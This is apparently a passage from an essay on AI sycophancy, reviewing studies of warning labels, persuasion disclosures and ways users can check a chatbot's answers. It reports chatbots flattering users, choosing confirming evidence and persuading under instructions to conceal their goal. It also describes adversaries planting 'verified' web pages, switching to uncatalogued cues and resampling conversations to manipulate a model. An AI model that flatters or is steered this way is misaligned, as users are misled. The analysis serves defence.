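| 50% | 100% | 65.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 100% | 17.4% |

Someone who saw the cue and knew from a bias catalogue how strongly it affected the model could lower their estimate from 83.5% to 65.5%. To lower it further, to 17.4%, they would have to suspect that most of the claims were false. That depends on who is sending the claims and why, which no list of model tendencies includes.

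Often the reader can't begin to correct for a tendency because they can't see the cue that triggered it. An investor who receives a screenshot of a chatbot's verdict doesn't see how the business partner described the situation to the chatbot, and a museum visitor who asks a chatbot for the closing time doesn't see the page that called it "verified".

The model's rejections are much more reliable. Of the adversary's 1,000 claims, it rejects five true ones and 450 false ones, so a rejection is right about 99% of the time. A reader who suspects that someone is pushing the model to accept claims can still take its rejections seriously, unless the adversary has found a different cue that makes the model reject true claims.

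### Tendencies missing from the list

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem as *strategic classification*. People who know which features a system rewards will change those features, and a rule that fitted the old data then stops working. In the similar *adversarial Goodhart effect*, someone learns which measure others rely on and deliberately breaks the link between that measure and what it was supposed to indicate. Users who discount a model's answers to correct for a known tendency are applying a rule of this kind, and an adversary who has read the same catalogue of tendencies can guess the rule.

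The adversary can then switch to a cue that isn't in the catalogue. In the example, endorsements of claims without the listed cue are right 90% of the time, so a user who has learned to distrust that cue should trust the other endorsements more than before. If the new cue has the same effect on the model, the user will see that the listed cue is absent and apply the 90% figure to endorsements that are right 17.4% of the time. Someone who had never heard of either cue would have used 83.5%, which is slightly closer to the true rate.

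AlpacaEval's length correction failed in much the same way when it raised a reply's score for being short, even though the reply answered no questions.

Discounting can still be worthwhile. Many adversaries won't know what the user has read, and an adversary who has to give up the best-known cue may be left with a weaker one. But the user can't work out how large the remaining error is, because it depends on tendencies that nobody has measured.

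### Evidence selected to fit a guess

A user who reasons correctly can also still reach a wrong conclusion by misjudging how the model chose its evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens when a chatbot offers examples that fit what the user already believes.

Their case is a guessing game. A player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the player is 70% sure the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and gives the other 30% to "any three even numbers". The chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12. The first rule always produces a sequence that goes up by two, while the second does so, let us suppose, one time in ten. The player's new confidence in the first rule should be

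0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 96%

That update is correct if the chatbot picked the example at random from those the true rule allows. If it picked an example to match the player's guess, the player would have seen such a sequence under either rule and should have stayed at 70%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each rule across many such players stays where it started, even though each player becomes surer of their own guess.

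In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, which was that all three must be even. When the sequences came from a prepared random list, 29.5% of the players found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose them with no special instructions, 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% who found it when the researchers told the model to confirm each guess. GPT-5.1 with no special instructions also raised players' confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic chatbot did.

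Random sequences, chosen without regard to the player's guess, helped players find the rule. When the model was told to contradict each guess, only 14.1% of players found it, about half the rate with random sequences and not reliably better than with sequences that confirmed the guess.

A player who knew how the chatbot was choosing its examples could correct for this perfectly by ignoring them. An adversary who plants pages for an assistant to find is also selecting evidence, but the user doesn't know this, so they have no reason to ignore it.

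### Whether people notice

Users can discount a sycophantic answer only if they suspect that it is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to improve two faulty machine-learning programs. Students worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. On average, they closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, and 5% with the sycophantic one.

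The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked them to compare the two, 17 of the 24 (71%) described no difference. With a sample this small, the figure in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about half to seven-eighths.

The students would have found the differences hard to spot, because nobody told them that the chatbots behaved differently, and each chatbot helped with a different program, so they never saw both respond to the same mistake. They were also novices, who were less likely than experts to recognise bad advice. The result suggests that people can miss sycophancy when they aren't looking for it, but we can't tell from it whether reading a bias catalogue first would have helped.

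Users may prefer the less reliable model. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The version told to put accuracy first did best in a separate test of factual questions under pressure, answering 82% correctly, compared with 60% for the unmodified version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified version. They never saw the factual test, but ordinary users don't see such tests either and have to go by how the conversation feels.

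People who notice sycophancy don't necessarily want to discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 9.5% expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it or related behaviour. Some positive posts compared it to the validation therapists offer.

Other users may know about the tendency but not how it affects them. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford linguist who worked on the study of how often models approve of users' actions, said that users are aware of the flattery but not that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic (HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026)). If he is right, a useful warning would have to describe the effect as well as the tendency.

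### Labels on an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings of both kinds. Their analysis covers 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

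In earlier experiments with a similar chatbot, a single sycophantic exchange lowered people's willingness to apologise or make amends by up to 28%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that the chatbot might agree with and validate the user even when the user was wrong. The strongest version also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

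The table gives each banner's effect relative to no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two columns. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief in being right | Intention to make amends |
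|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus its harms | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both sycophancy labels lowered trust in the chatbot, made it seem a little less objective, and made people less keen to use it again. Neither label clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Describing the harms had no detectable further effect, which is some evidence against the idea that people only need to learn what sycophancy does to them.

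The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. The strongest label met that standard on the measure of making amends. On belief in being right, the intervals for both sycophancy labels include improvements of nearly 0.2, so the labels may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't confirm.

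We also can't tell what share of the chatbot's influence such a benefit would represent, because everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot and no comparison group received ordinary advice. If the sycophancy shifted people's views by only 0.2, a label that reduced the shift by 0.09 would have removed almost half of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the labels didn't have more effect. The influence may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't change those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it is flattering them. The label's wording makes this easy, because someone who is sure they were right can read "even when you are wrong" and conclude that the label doesn't apply to them.

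Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Over-reliance on wrong answers is a different problem from flattery, but the result fits the same pattern of people learning about a weakness and still following the advice.

### Warnings about a chatbot that argues

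Warnings had a clearer effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint on two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the model would take.

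Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by an average of 48% (95% confidence interval, 37% to 60%). On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific warning, which named the side, reduced it by 3.5. The difference between the two warnings was not significant.

The percentage is less certain than its interval suggests. It is an average of 32 percentages, one for each combination of warning with a topic or style of argument. The average reduction was 2.06 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Dividing the reduction by the shift gives about 24%, although the two averages may weight the comparisons differently.

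The 48% figure could also be too low. The model usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Some of the shift without a warning was therefore probably not caused by persuasion, and the warning may have removed more than 48% of the shift that was. The reduction in points doesn't have this problem because it compares randomly assigned groups.

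A British experiment found a similar reduction from a more specific disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 people talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any label and by 13.1 with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It rose by 6.3 when people saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

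The plain label probably failed because it told participants nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The AI-only banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect either. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. These results suggest that such notices do little to help people resist what the chatbot writes.

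### Why the results differ

The two sets of results may be closer than "no reliable effect" and "cut by half" suggest, because they are on different scales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate 3.7 points with a *d* of 0.15, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points. If attitudes in the American experiments were about as widely spread, the average reduction of 2.06 points would be a *d* of roughly 0.08, similar to the sycophancy labels' effect on people's belief that they were right. The British disclosure had a larger effect, at 0.25.

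Part of the difference may therefore come from how precisely the studies measured their effects. The political experiments measured each person's attitude before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how right people felt with a single question, asked only after the conversation, so an effect of the same size is harder to detect.

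The tasks also require different kinds of resistance. Participants in the American experiments usually heard arguments against their own view, so they could resist by keeping it. Someone whose chatbot agrees that they treated a friend fairly can resist only by doubting a conclusion they already liked. A warning that makes people more stubborn would look like a success in the experiments, but it would do nothing for the chatbot user, or do some harm.

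The British experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. Its chatbot argued for the assigned policy whatever the participant thought, and the researchers found no sign that the disclosure worked differently on people who already supported the policy. But the tests they describe seem to concern anger and counterarguing, and may not cover attitude change.

Politics alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic models cause in political discussions. Those discussions were also political, but the model was agreeing with people.

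The warnings also differed. Saying that a chatbot has instructions to persuade implies that someone has a motive, and people have plenty of practice resisting salespeople and campaigners. The sycophancy labels described a habit of the chatbot and implied no opponent. An experiment could separate these explanations by having half of the participants talk to a chatbot that agreed with them and half to one that argued against them. Within each half, some would read a warning about a habit and others a warning about a motive.

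### What blanket distrust would cost

In the political experiments, people who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have counted as perfectly protected. A smaller shift in attitudes doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because some of the chatbot's arguments were presumably sound and some of the change may have been reasonable. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is reassuring, but they didn't test whether the warning made people reject accurate advice.

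That loss could matter, because ordinary advice can help on balance even when it is sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, disproportionately offering points in favour of what the user was already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most experts in an accompanying survey had predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

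Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement, but the experiment suggests that a user who dismissed all advice from a sycophantic model would often lose useful information. Dismissing the advice makes more sense when an adversary chooses the input, as in the invented example, where a model that was right 83.5% of the time became usually wrong. Users need a way to tell these two situations apart, and a general warning about sycophancy doesn't provide one because it applies equally to both.

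### Who had control of the model

In each of these experiments with warnings, the people running the chatbot wrote instructions that made it flatter or persuade. None of them tested a case where a third party triggers a tendency in an assistant that is otherwise working normally for its user.

This limits what they imply about defending against such an attack. The disclosure that worked in Britain came from the operator, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an operator could describe the chatbot's purpose misleadingly. Someone who plants a false closing time on a web page won't attach a disclosure. A general warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested is more promising here because it doesn't need the adversary's cooperation. But it directs suspicion at the assistant's motives, when the user in the museum example should be suspicious of the page instead.

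In a direct test, people would use an assistant that searches the web to answer questions they don't know the answers to. Some of the pages it finds would contain a false claim marked as verified, and others would contain a true claim marked the same way. Some participants would first read a warning about the tendency. If the warning worked, they would reject more of the false answers than the other participants, but no more of the true ones. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether people stop paying attention to the warning, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think could happen with their own.

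### Seeing the input, asking again and checking

A user can try to remove the adversary's influence instead of guessing how much to discount the model's answer. One way is to check what the model was given. The investor can ask for the whole conversation and see whether the partner gave a one-sided account, and the museum visitor can open the page the answer was based on.

A complete conversation can still mislead, because the sender may have chosen it from several. In the invented example, the model endorses a false claim without the cue only 10% of the time. If the sender asks ten times and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one endorsement is

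1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The transcript the investor receives would then contain no cue and nothing suspicious. The investor can avoid this problem by asking the model the question directly, because the sender can't control which reply comes back.

When asking again, a user can also leave out the cue, for example by turning a statement into a neutral question. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models are much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user sounds certain or writes in the first person. Asking the model to convert a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Someone checking the partner's story could therefore ask what each side might reasonably say, without revealing which side they are on.

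Users should ask the new question in a fresh conversation, preferably with the chatbot's memory of them switched off. Even a question with no cue may get a flattering answer if the model has a record of what the user thinks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that stored user profiles caused the largest increases in agreement, with a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

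Users can also ask twice, with opposite cues, and compare the answers. A journalist tried this informally for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When the journalist suggested that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT partly agreed. In a fresh chat, it answered the opposite suggestion with "Broadly, yes". One pair of replies proves little, since a model's answers vary anyway, but a large change between the two would be a good reason not to rely on either. An organiser can test an automated judge in the same way by swapping the author labels on two answers, or removing their formatting, and having the judge score them again.

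In the invented example, suppose the user asks the model about the adversary's 1,000 claims again without the cue, and the model endorses only claims that it had also endorsed with the cue. Endorsements of false claims fall by four-fifths, from 450 to 90, while endorsements of true claims fall only from 95 to 90. Half of the remaining endorsements are still wrong because the adversary chose mostly false claims, and rewording the question can't change that. The user also can't deliberately remove a cue that they don't recognise, although rewriting the whole question from scratch will remove some by accident.

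The surest remedy is therefore to check the claim without relying on the model. This works whichever tendency the adversary exploited, documented or not. Checking takes time, so it makes sense to save it for answers that matter and for those that someone else had a reason to influence. The check also has to be independent, because a second chatbot may share the first one's tendencies or find the same planted page, and other websites may have copied the false claim. The museum visitor can call the museum. The investor has no fact to look up, but can ask the other partner what happened.
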